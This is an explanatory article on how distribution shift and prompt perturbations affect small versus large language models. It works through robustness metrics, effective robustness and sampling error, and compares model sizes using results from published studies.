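# Distribution Shift and Brittleness in Small and Large Language Models

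## What do small model, distribution shift and brittleness mean?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue text that a person gives it. A small language model is one that needs relatively little computing power, so it can often run on a phone or laptop instead of in a data center. Models of any size do best on inputs that resemble their training data, and people's real questions only partly resemble that data. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use. Brittleness is a large or erratic loss of performance after a change that should matter little or not at all, such as a typo. Small models have a reputation for being more brittle than large ones.

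*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) gives an example from school algebra. Two dog walkers, Denali and Nate, look after 16 and 12 dogs and earn a fee per dog. The ratio of their pay is the same whether Denali takes on $4x$ more dogs or $x$ of Nate's dogs move to Denali. So $(16+4x)/12 = (16+x)/(12-x)$, and the nonzero solution is $x = 5$. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, solved this in all five attempts. The researchers then rewrote the problem in four ways, keeping the numbers. The mildest rewrite only changed the letter for the unknown, but the model failed every attempt at all four versions.

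The case is striking but is weak evidence about size. Llama 3.1 405B, about fifty times as large, also fell to zero on three of the four versions. One of the rewrites also looks faulty. It turns the dogs into books, and Bob gives some of his *signed copies* to Alice, but the ratio involves Alice's *first editions*. On a literal reading, her first editions stay at 16, the equation changes, and the answer is 8, which is wrong according to the answer key. Across the full set of 130 problems and 520 rewrites, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on the rewrites (24% against 21%), though it got about four in five of the original problems wrong, so its score had little room to fall.

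The usual claim about small models has three parts:

- Smaller models lose more than larger ones when the inputs shift.
- Training data that resembles the intended use reduces the loss.
- Test suites should include shifted inputs on purpose, so that developers see the loss before users do.

The second and third parts could be true even if the first is false. Researchers disagree about the first part, even for typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models keep more of their accuracy as typos increase, while *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) concludes that size does not guarantee robustness. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier studies of this kind tested mainly smaller models with downloadable weights and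 assumed that scale would fix the problem, which helps explain why the question stayed open.

### What counts as small in late 2026

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. A small model usually has fewer than about 10 billion parameters, though the cutoff varies between studies.

A more practical definition uses memory. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, a set of phone tests by an independent evaluation company, counts a model as small if it fits in 8 GB after compression, including the working memory for about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. At 4 bits per parameter, the most compact format in those tests, 8 GB would hold 16 billion parameters with no room left for the text, so the two definitions cover roughly the same models.

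An app on an ordinary phone can't count on having even 8 GB of memory. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who builds models for phones warns that an app can reliably use only about 2 GB on a device with 8 GB, and that new phones are coming out with less memory because memory has become expensive.

Several current models fit these limits:

- Apple's AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and runs on the device. Its sibling AFM 3 Core Advanced, which handles dictation and spoken voices, has 20 billion, but keeps most of them in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time.
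- Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B are phone models that take up about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB, according to The Decoder. The "E" stands for effective parameters, those active when the model runs. On Pixel phones, as Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, reports, the offline uses include trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart-home control.
- Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* is a phone model for agent work, meaning that it plans, calls other software and carries out tasks of several steps.

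Just above the line sits Gemma 4 12B, which Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, present as a model for laptops.

Parameter count can overstate or understate a model's size. AFM 3 Core Advanced takes up a lot of storage but is small when it runs. Bonsai 27B has 27 billion parameters, which would fill 54 GB at the standard 16 bits each, but PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes a 3.9 GB version that fits on an iPhone. That version is small by the memory rule, even though it has nearly three times as many parameters as the parameter rule allows.

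### How developers make a small model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six FLOPs per parameter per token. Liquid AI pretrained its models of about 1 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens, which works out to about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. A model with 70 billion parameters would use the same compute on 400 billion tokens. A small model can therefore have had a great deal of training, so a comparison of models by size may reflect differences other than size, such as the amount of training.

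In distillation, a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. For example, *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple's AFM 3 models were distilled from unspecified models in Google's Gemini family. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which loses some precision. It shrank Bonsai 27B from 54 GB to 3.9 GB. Distillation and quantization may each affect robustness separately from model size.

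In-context examples, or "shots", are worked examples that a user or tester places in the prompt before the real question. They do not change the model's parameters. In an eight-shot arithmetic test, the prompt contains eight problems with step-by-step solutions, followed by a ninth for the model to solve. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples.

Two tests, MMLU and GSM8K, appear often in this literature. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems with numerical answers, so guessing scores close to zero. Both date from 2021 and are public, and Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) note in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the questions in such tests may have been in a model's training data. That would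 inflate the model's clean score (its score on the unaltered test) and make any later drop look worse.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians treat a data set as a sample from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input. If $P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution behind the training data and $P_{\text{use}}$ is the one behind the inputs in use, a distribution shift is any case where $P_{\text{use}} \neq P_{\text{train}}$. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Nobody can say exactly where that boundary lies for a model trained on much of the internet, so most studies compare results on two sets of test questions, one familiar in style and one changed.

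The mildest change is to surface form: typos, stray spaces, a paraphrase, a different layout. Researchers call such a change a perturbation when it is deliberate and leaves the correct answer the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added misspellings and garbled characters to 100 problems from GSM8K. Microsoft's phi4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, scored 0.72 on the clean problems and 0.47 on the noisy ones, under a scoring rule that gives more weight to heavier damage. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0.98 to 0.99. These results fit the usual claim that smaller models are more brittle, but the two models differ in more than size, since o4-mini is built for reasoning, and OpenAI has not published its parameter count.

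A second kind of shift brings new instances of a known problem type. GSM-Symbolic, a test by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turns 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and fills in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. A model that has learned the method should do as well on the variants as on the originals, so a lower score on the variants suggests that it memorized the originals. But it is hard to change only the instance. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger than those in the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder.

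The subject matter or the language can also change. A phone assistant tuned on English cooking questions may get questions about medication, or cooking questions in Thai. The vocabulary and the facts are then different, and the assistant may fail because it lacks the necessary knowledge, which is not brittleness.

Another kind of shift is a new task, where the model has to do something different with its input. For example, an assistant tuned to summarize messages might be asked to plan and book a trip. A smaller shift of this kind is a question that the model should object to instead of answering. Golsefid included arithmetic problems with impossible premises. On these problems, the small model phi4-mini objected in 47% of cases, while three models hosted online by their developers objected in only 7 to 8%. All the models were instructed to return a number, which probably discouraged objections.

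The last kind changes no single input, only the mix of common and rare requests. Suppose a model gets 95% of common requests right and 40% of rare ones. If one request in twenty is rare, its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.92.$$

If the model moves to a setting where three requests in ten are rare, the same sum gives about 0.79. The model has not changed and is no worse at either kind of request. Any weakness on rare material was already there, but it was hidden when fewer requests were rare.

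All five kinds of shift can arise without anyone wanting the model to fail, and this natural shift is the subject here. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for the input that does the most damage. The same typo can be natural or adversarial, depending on how it was produced. The multilingual typo study uses real keyboard layouts to generate the errors a hurried typist would make, while an attacker would try thousands of misspellings and keep the one that broke the model. Some test suites mix natural shift with attacks. Golsefid's includes conflicting instructions that range from mild suggestions to fake administrator commands, and the strongest of these are a security matter.

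### Brittleness as a quantity

A drop in the average score captures only part of brittleness. A model might lose ten questions and gain ten others when the wording changes, and its average would not move at all. Romanou and colleagues therefore measure how often the answer to one and the same question flips between right and wrong. They put each question to a model in many versions, checking that no version changes the right answer or removes information the model needs, and mark each response 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of all these marks, $Y$, splits into two parts:

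$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder for the model than others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance across versions of the same question, averaged over questions. The brittleness score is the share $V_{\text{prompt}}/\operatorname{Var}(Y)$.

For example, suppose a model answers two questions in four versions each, getting the first right every time and the second right twice. Its average over the eight answers is 0.75, so the total variance is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.125 and the brittleness score is two thirds. If the model had failed the second question in every version, it would be less accurate, but its brittleness score would be 0 because its result on each question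 would be the same in every version.

Because the score is a share, a model that is nearly always right can still score high if its few errors depend on the wording. Chance can also raise the score, since many models vary their answers a little even when the prompt stays the same. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and could not separate that variation from the effect of the wording, so they treat $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as an upper bound.

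## How can the robustness of a small and a large model be compared fairly?

The same test results can make either a small or a large model look more brittle, depending on which of several reasonable measures of loss is used. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on three sets of questions before and after rewording. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects, Google's Gemma 3 1B fell 2.7 points, from 38.8% to 36.1%. Gemma 3 27B, from the same family, fell 9.5 points, from 76.5% to 67.0%. The large model lost over three times as many points but answered nearly twice as many of the reworded questions correctly.

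Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, was instructed to replace words with synonyms while preserving the meaning and leaving technical terms alone. For a separate version of each test, it changed the grammar but kept the vocabulary, for example by moving a clause to the front of the sentence. All 23 models answered without worked examples. On MMLU, synonyms lowered their scores by 7.7 points on average, and changes in grammar by only 1.6.

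Kostić and colleagues then correlated the losses from synonyms with model size. On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more (a correlation of 0.84). They tended to lose less on SQuAD, where a model finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage (−0.47), and on AMEGA, a set of open questions about clinical cases (−0.67). Kostić and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably make a model robust and that its effect depends on the task. But these correlations all use the loss in points, and the MMLU result changes under other measures.

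### Drops in points and in proportion

If $c$ is the clean score, $s$ the score on the shifted test and $g$ the score from pure guessing, three simple measures are:

- the absolute drop, $c - s$, in percentage points;
- the relative drop, $(c - s)/c$, which *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) calls the performance drop rate;
- the chance-adjusted drop, $(c - s)/(c - g)$, which is the loss as a share of the score above guessing.

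The reason for subtracting $g$ is that points from guessing don't depend on understanding the question. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its score is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k.$$

Under this simple model, Gemma 3 1B has learned about 18% of the answers and Gemma 3 27B about 69%. Rewording can only take away answers that a model had learned, and the small model has far fewer of those.

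The table shows the three measures for three pairs of models, using Kostić and colleagues' MMLU results with synonyms. Qwen3 is a family of models from Alibaba.

| Model | Clean score | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-adjusted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 12.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 11.0% | 15.5% |
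| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 11.6% | 16.8% |

Someone could make large models look more brittle by picking the Gemma pair and reporting points, or less brittle by picking the Qwen pair and adjusting for chance. In the Llama pair, the large model loses more points, the relative drops are nearly equal, and the small model loses more after adjusting for chance.

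The adjustment stops working for models that score close to guessing. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7, 0.7 points above guessing, and lost 0.9, so its chance-adjusted drop is a meaningless 129%. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3, well below guessing, and gained 0.3 points. A model that always picked one of the four letters would score about 25, so many of Gemma's responses probably named no valid option. Gemma had no above-chance accuracy to lose, so its steady score reflects a floor effect rather than robustness. A plot of absolute drops against size would still show both models as small and stable.

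A similar problem occurs at the top of the scale. On SQuAD, where answers are scored out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answer, Gemma 3 1B lost 4.4 points from 77.6 and Gemma 3 27B lost 2.9 from 90.1. The small model looks more brittle in points, but its shortfall from a perfect score grew by about 20%, compared with 29% for the large model. This ceiling effect occurs because a model near the top has few errors, so even a small loss of points can be a large proportional increase in errors.

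The synonyms may also have put models that knew more at a disadvantage. In a published example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", despite the instruction to leave technical terms alone. The change removed a useful cue for any model that knew the standard term but did not affect one that was guessing. Part of the large models' drop on MMLU may therefore come from faulty rewording.

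### Effective robustness

All three measures still mix up robustness with how good the model was to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They tested 204 image classifiers, which are models that name the object in a photo, under 213 conditions. When they plotted accuracy on a shifted test against clean accuracy, ordinary models fell close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

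$$\rho = s - \beta(c),$$

where $\beta(c)$ is the shifted score that the line predicts for a model with clean score $c$. A model with $\rho = 0$ loses exactly as much as its clean score would lead one to expect.

The line is straight only when accuracy is plotted on a nonlinear scale. Taori and colleagues used the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, where $p$ is the accuracy. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%, because it halves the errors.

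For example, suppose the line for some shift corresponds to halving the odds of a correct answer. A small model with a clean score of 60% has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.75, or a score of 43%. A large model with a clean score of 90% has odds of 9, which fall to 4.5, or 82%. If the small model loses 17 points and the large one 8, as the line predicts, both have an effective robustness of zero. If the small model instead scores 50% on the shifted test, it has lost 10 points, still more than the large model, but it is 7 points above the line and so is the more robust of the two by this measure.

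How well this works depends on how closely models follow the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. For several shifts, the line accounted for over 99% of the variation in shifted scores, on a scale much like the logit. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found much the same with another set of image changes. Larger classifiers lost less accuracy, but their higher clean accuracy fully explained the advantage.

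The closest equivalent for language is *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD as the clean test and 15 other data sets, with texts such as news articles, product reviews and medical papers, as the shifted tests. Within the GPT-2 and BERT families, both fine-tuned on SQuAD, size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness. However, the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about models with 7 or 70 billion.

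How a model had learned the task mattered more. Models used zero-shot or with in-context examples were well above the line for fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other data sets. Developers often have to choose between a small fine-tuned model and a large prompted one, and comparing the two mixes the effect of size with the effect of fine-tuning.

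The same method can be applied to the MMLU scores with synonyms. Leaving out the two models at or below guessing, a least-squares line through the other 21 is

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) \approx -0.21 + 0.78\,\operatorname{logit}(c),$$

and every one of them is within 1.5 points of it. Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B are each about 0.1 points below the line, so their losses of 2.7 and 9.5 points are both ordinary for their clean scores. The two Llama models in the table are also on the line. Qwen3 4B is 1.4 points below it and Qwen3 235B 0.4 below, a slight advantage for the larger model. One weakness is that Gemma 3 1B is the only one of the 21 with a clean score under 50%, so it partly determines the line it is judged by. Still, the strong link between size and loss on MMLU looks mostly like a link between clean score and loss.

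Effective robustness is measured against a line that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on clean data, but some shifts have no such line. When Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumors in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one. The measure also needs a clean test that is equally familiar to all the models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem for image models trained on different photo collections. The problem is worse for language models because their developers rarely publish their training data. If leaked test questions inflated a model's clean score, the model will fall below the line even if it handles new wording well.

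### Losses from a harder domain

A model may score lower on a new subject because it failed to transfer what it had learned, or only because the new material is harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) separates these explanations by also comparing the model's score with what it would have scored if trained on the new domain. Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two other domains, B and C, a drop of 15 points on both. If the same model would have scored 80 on B after training on B, and 70 on C after training on C, then it is only 5 points short of what was achievable on B, and it scores 5 points higher on C than it would have if trained on C.

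The loss against the model's own score at home is the source drop. The loss against a model trained on the new domain is the target drop. They are related by

$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + \text{difference in difficulty},$$

where the difference in difficulty is the score of a model trained and tested on the old domain minus the score of one trained and tested on the new domain.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops over more than 14,000 domain shifts, with 21 models and seven tasks. When fine-tuned models judged whether one sentence follows from another, the difference in difficulty explained 83% of the variation in source drops but only 6% of the variation in target drops. So a large source drop often reflects the difficulty of the test more than the robustness of the model. Most studies report only the source drop, because the target drop requires labeled data from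 the new domain and, for fine-tuned models, another training run.

This study also gives some support to the usual claim that larger models are more robust. Larger fine-tuned models generally had smaller drops than smaller ones of the same family, most clearly in classification. Drops also tended to shrink with size among Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which were given only a few examples in the prompt, though the trends were mixed. However, the drops are measured in points and the larger models also had higher clean scores, so the pattern could partly reflect the same confounding that Taori and colleagues found.

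The two drops call for different remedies. Suppose a small model scores 80 on everyday questions and 60 on medical ones, while a large model scores 90 and 80. If training on medical data would raise the small model's medical score only to 62, then 18 of its 20 lost points come from the difficulty of medicine for a model of that size, and better-matched data could recover only two. If training would raise the score to 78, nearly all of the loss comes from the training data.

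### Sampling error

A test contains a limited number of questions, and another equally good set would give a slightly different drop. To estimate that uncertainty, give each question a 1 if the model got it right before the change and wrong after, a −1 if the reverse happened, and a 0 if nothing changed. The average of these marks is the absolute drop, $D$. If a share $q$ of the $n$ questions changed outcome in either direction, the standard error of the drop is

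$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q - D^2}{n}}.$$

If 10% of the questions change outcome and the drop is small, the standard error of one model's drop is 3.2 points with 100 questions and 1.0 with 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two models' drops is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large if their errors are independent, or 4.5 and 1.4 points. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, which means almost 9 points with 100 questions and almost 3 with 1,000.

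Paraphrasing can realistically change the outcome of 10% of questions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports an English multiple-choice test in which paraphrasing turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which implies that the test had about 2,500 questions and that about 10% of them changed outcome. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing changed the outcome of up to 23% of questions, even though overall accuracy typically moved by 5 points or less.

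Many claims about size rest on differences too small for their tests to detect reliably. If the true gap between two models' drops is 2 points and 10% of each model's outcomes change, a test needs about 3,900 questions to detect the gap four times out of five. A test of 100 questions can show only very large gaps, such as the one Golsefid found between phi4-mini and o4-mini on noisy arithmetic. Kostić and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SQuAD. By exact match, Gemma 3 1B lost 4.2 points and Gemma 3 27B lost 4.3, which shows no sign of a size effect. Qwen3 4B lost 5.8 points and Qwen3 235B lost 2.1. If 10% of each model's outcomes changed, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which is suggestive. But with 23 models to choose from, a few gaps that large will turn up by chance.

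Their version of MMLU had 15,858 questions, enough to detect much smaller differences, but not all of those in the table. If a fifth of Gemma 3 1B's answers changed outcome, the standard error of its drop would be about 0.35 points. Because the model scored only 13.8 points above guessing, its chance-adjusted drop of 19.6% would then be uncertain by about 2.6 percentage points, too much to distinguish it from the large model's 18.4%. The difference between Qwen3 4B (23.7%) and Qwen3 235B (15.5%) is far too large to be sampling error.

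Researchers can reduce the error without writing more questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing, which means comparing two models question by question, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. To compare drops in accuracy, one would subtract the large model's change on each question from the small model's and take the standard error of those differences. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question also reduces the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, on which an ordinary comparison of two models needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

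Some common practices make the error look smaller than it is. One is to count ten misspelled versions of each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent questions, even though a model that lacks the knowledge for one version will probably fail all ten. The variants in GSM-Symbolic are not independent either. In Evan Miller's examples with related questions, the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. When a language model grades the answers, as in AMEGA, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add more error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that leaving out such sources made standard errors 53 to 70% too small.

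Repeated runs of the same prompt can separate chance variation from the effect of altering the prompt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared asking a multiple-choice question again with asking it after reordering the options. Reordering changed answers clearly more often than repetition did for only one model, gpt-6-luna. Without the repeated runs, all the changes seen after reordering would have looked like brittleness. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a general test, which collects many answers to both the original and the altered prompt and checks whether answers differ more between the two groups than within the original group.

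### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses models from one family that had the same training and differ only in size. *Who Flips?* (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when given a counterargument. Larger models within a family could be steadier, but size did not predict steadiness across families. Models that share a family name can still differ in more than size. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B are separate releases. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 235B differ in design, because the smaller model uses all its parameters at once, while the larger one activates only about 22 billion at a time.

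Both models should get the same prompts, the same number of worked examples and the same kind of fine-tuning, if any. Each should answer every question in its clean and altered forms, and repeat the clean form to show how much its answers vary when the question stays the same. Responses in an invalid format should be counted separately, because a very small model may be able to answer a question but fail to give the answer as a single letter.

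No single measure is enough. A user choosing a model mostly needs the score on the shifted test, where Gemma 3 27B is far ahead of Gemma 3 1B regardless of how much each model's score drops. A researcher asking whether larger models are more robust needs a measure that accounts for the clean score, and should also look at how often answers change. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but lost 6 and 8 points of accuracy respectively. Qwen2.5 7B more often changed one wrong answer to another, which doesn't lower accuracy.

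More accurate models also tend to be more consistent. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six data sets. They presented each question in 24 forms, varying the wording, the examples and other settings, and counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers were the same. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, so a less accurate small model will nearly always look less consistent.

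One way to make the comparison fair is to choose models of different sizes that have the same clean score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested such a pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, their accuracy differed by one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Even with only 100 questions, that gap is more than three standard errors. This is only one pair on one test, but accuracy does not explain why the larger model was more consistent here.

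## Do smaller models lose more when only the wording or format changes?

Smaller models often lose more than larger ones when a question contains typos or stray characters, but the gap depends heavily on the type of change. The broadest evidence comes from Brittlebench, a test suite by Romanou and colleagues at Meta. On average, its worst changes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11.5 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 5.7. Most of that difference comes from characters added around the prompt and from added context, and little of it comes from typos.

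### Results from Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues altered questions from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, in four ways:

- **Word changes:** typos, missing common words such as "of", extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
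- **Paraphrase:** new vocabulary, new grammar or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. A language model reviewed 2,400 examples of the word changes most likely to distort meaning and judged that only five changed or removed essential information in the questions.

The table shows how many points each model lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column averages the four groups.

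| Model | Clean score | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
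| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Padding and added context account for about 90% of the gap between the two Llama models. Quotation marks cut the 8B model's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, and a persona cut it to 28.7%.

Part of this loss probably comes from trouble with the answer format. The scoring program accepted only a letter inside a required tag. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%, well below the score expected from guessing, so many responses probably contained no usable answer. Such failures matter to a developer whose software has to read the answer, but they don't show that the model misunderstood the question.

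Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more robust to padding. The 8B model lost more than twice as many points as the 4B model, entirely because of quotation marks. It lost no points with extra spaces and only 1.6 with line breaks. If quotation marks were excluded, the average loss would be 3.8 points for the 4B model, 2.9 for the 8B and 3.6 for the 32B, and the 8B model would look the most robust.

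Losses from word changes track model size more regularly. Typos were the worst word change for all three Qwen3 models, and the loss shrank with each step up in size. But the larger models also had higher clean scores. Measured in odds, as for effective robustness, typos left each of the three with about 64% of its original odds of a right answer, so the larger models' advantage is no more than their clean scores predict. Size gave a modest advantage in Llama 3.1, where typos left the 8B model with 67% of its odds and the 70B model with 74%. These averages are uncertain because they come from only six tests. The 95% interval for the loss from the worst word change runs from 5.0 to 17.2 points for the Llama 8B model and from 4.2 to 15.5 for the 70B model.

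Romanou and colleagues conclude that the most capable models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller ones, which challenges the assumption that scale will solve the problem. GPT-5 lost as much to word changes as Qwen3 4B did. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews ways to reduce this sensitivity, gives the older example of Llama 2 70B, whose score varied by 45 points between its best and worst prompts. But comparisons across companies don't separate the effects of size and training, and within both families in the table the largest model had the smallest average loss. These findings are compatible, since a larger model can lose less than a smaller one and still lose a lot.

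Large models' scores also fall sharply on some tasks. On HumanEval, a coding test, word changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damaged words into their code, for example writing the variable `number` as `numbe r`, so the programs didn't run. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5 points.

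### Variance, rankings and reasoning

To get one brittleness score for a model $m$, Romanou and colleagues add up the variances over all tests $b$ before dividing:

$$\Pi_m = \frac{\sum_b P_{mb}}{\sum_b V_{mb}},$$

where $P_{mb}$ is the variance across versions of the same question and $V_{mb}$ is the total variance. The score was about one half for most of the downloadable models, large and small, and above one quarter for the two commercial ones.

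A small and a large model can have similar scores without being equally reliable. A model that guessed at random on every version would score close to 1, because its results would show almost no stable differences between questions. A weak model can therefore get the same score as a strong one whose few errors depend on the wording.

A single change altered the ranking of the six downloadable models in 63% of cases, counting even one swap between neighbors. Spaces around punctuation left the order mostly intact, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 to the clean order, while quotation marks lowered the correlation to 0.67. On the six-test average, Qwen3 8B normally beats Qwen3 4B by 2.8 points, but with quotation marks it trails by 6.5 points.

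Real prompts can have several flaws at once. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes on Qwen3 8B with MMLU questions and found that a second change usually lowered accuracy further. Some pairs lowered it by about 45%, and the order of the two changes could alter the effect. They did not test pairs on any other model, so it is unclear whether larger models lose less accuracy when changes are combined.

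Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. Typos, missing common words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first. Its accuracy without these changes was 92.0% when answering directly and 93.0% with reasoning, so its errors increased by about a third either way. GPT-5 also graded the written reasoning as worse after these changes, which may be why reasoning didn't help more.

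### Typos and missing accents

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested 18 models. With one typo for every ten words, the relative drop in performance among Gemma 3 models shrank from 9.9% at 1 billion parameters to 5.7% at 4 billion and 3.7% at 12 billion. In OLMo 2, a family trained mainly on English, it shrank from 9.5% at 1 billion to 7.9% at 7 billion and 4.3% at 13 billion. In Qwen3, the drop was 5.7% at both 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and 8.2% at 4 billion.

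The larger Gemma model's advantage almost disappears when losses are measured in points. The published scores imply that the 1B model lost about 2.4 points and the 12B model about 2.3. The small model lost a larger share only because its clean score was about 24, against 61 for the large one. Language mattered about as much as size. Averaged over the tests, typos lowered the Gemma models' Russian score by 11.9%, while their English score rose by 2%.

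*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French text or added typos, changing at most about one word in ten. Accuracy fell by 1.8, 1.3 and 0.7 points for Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, and by 1.3, 1.2 and 0.6 points for Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B. The differences between sizes are small, but in both families the larger models lost less.

The larger models' confidence was not consistently steadier. Yu and colleagues also measured the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. It worsened by 0.011 for both the smallest and the largest Gemma model. A larger model may keep the right answer more often even though its confidence becomes just as unreliable.

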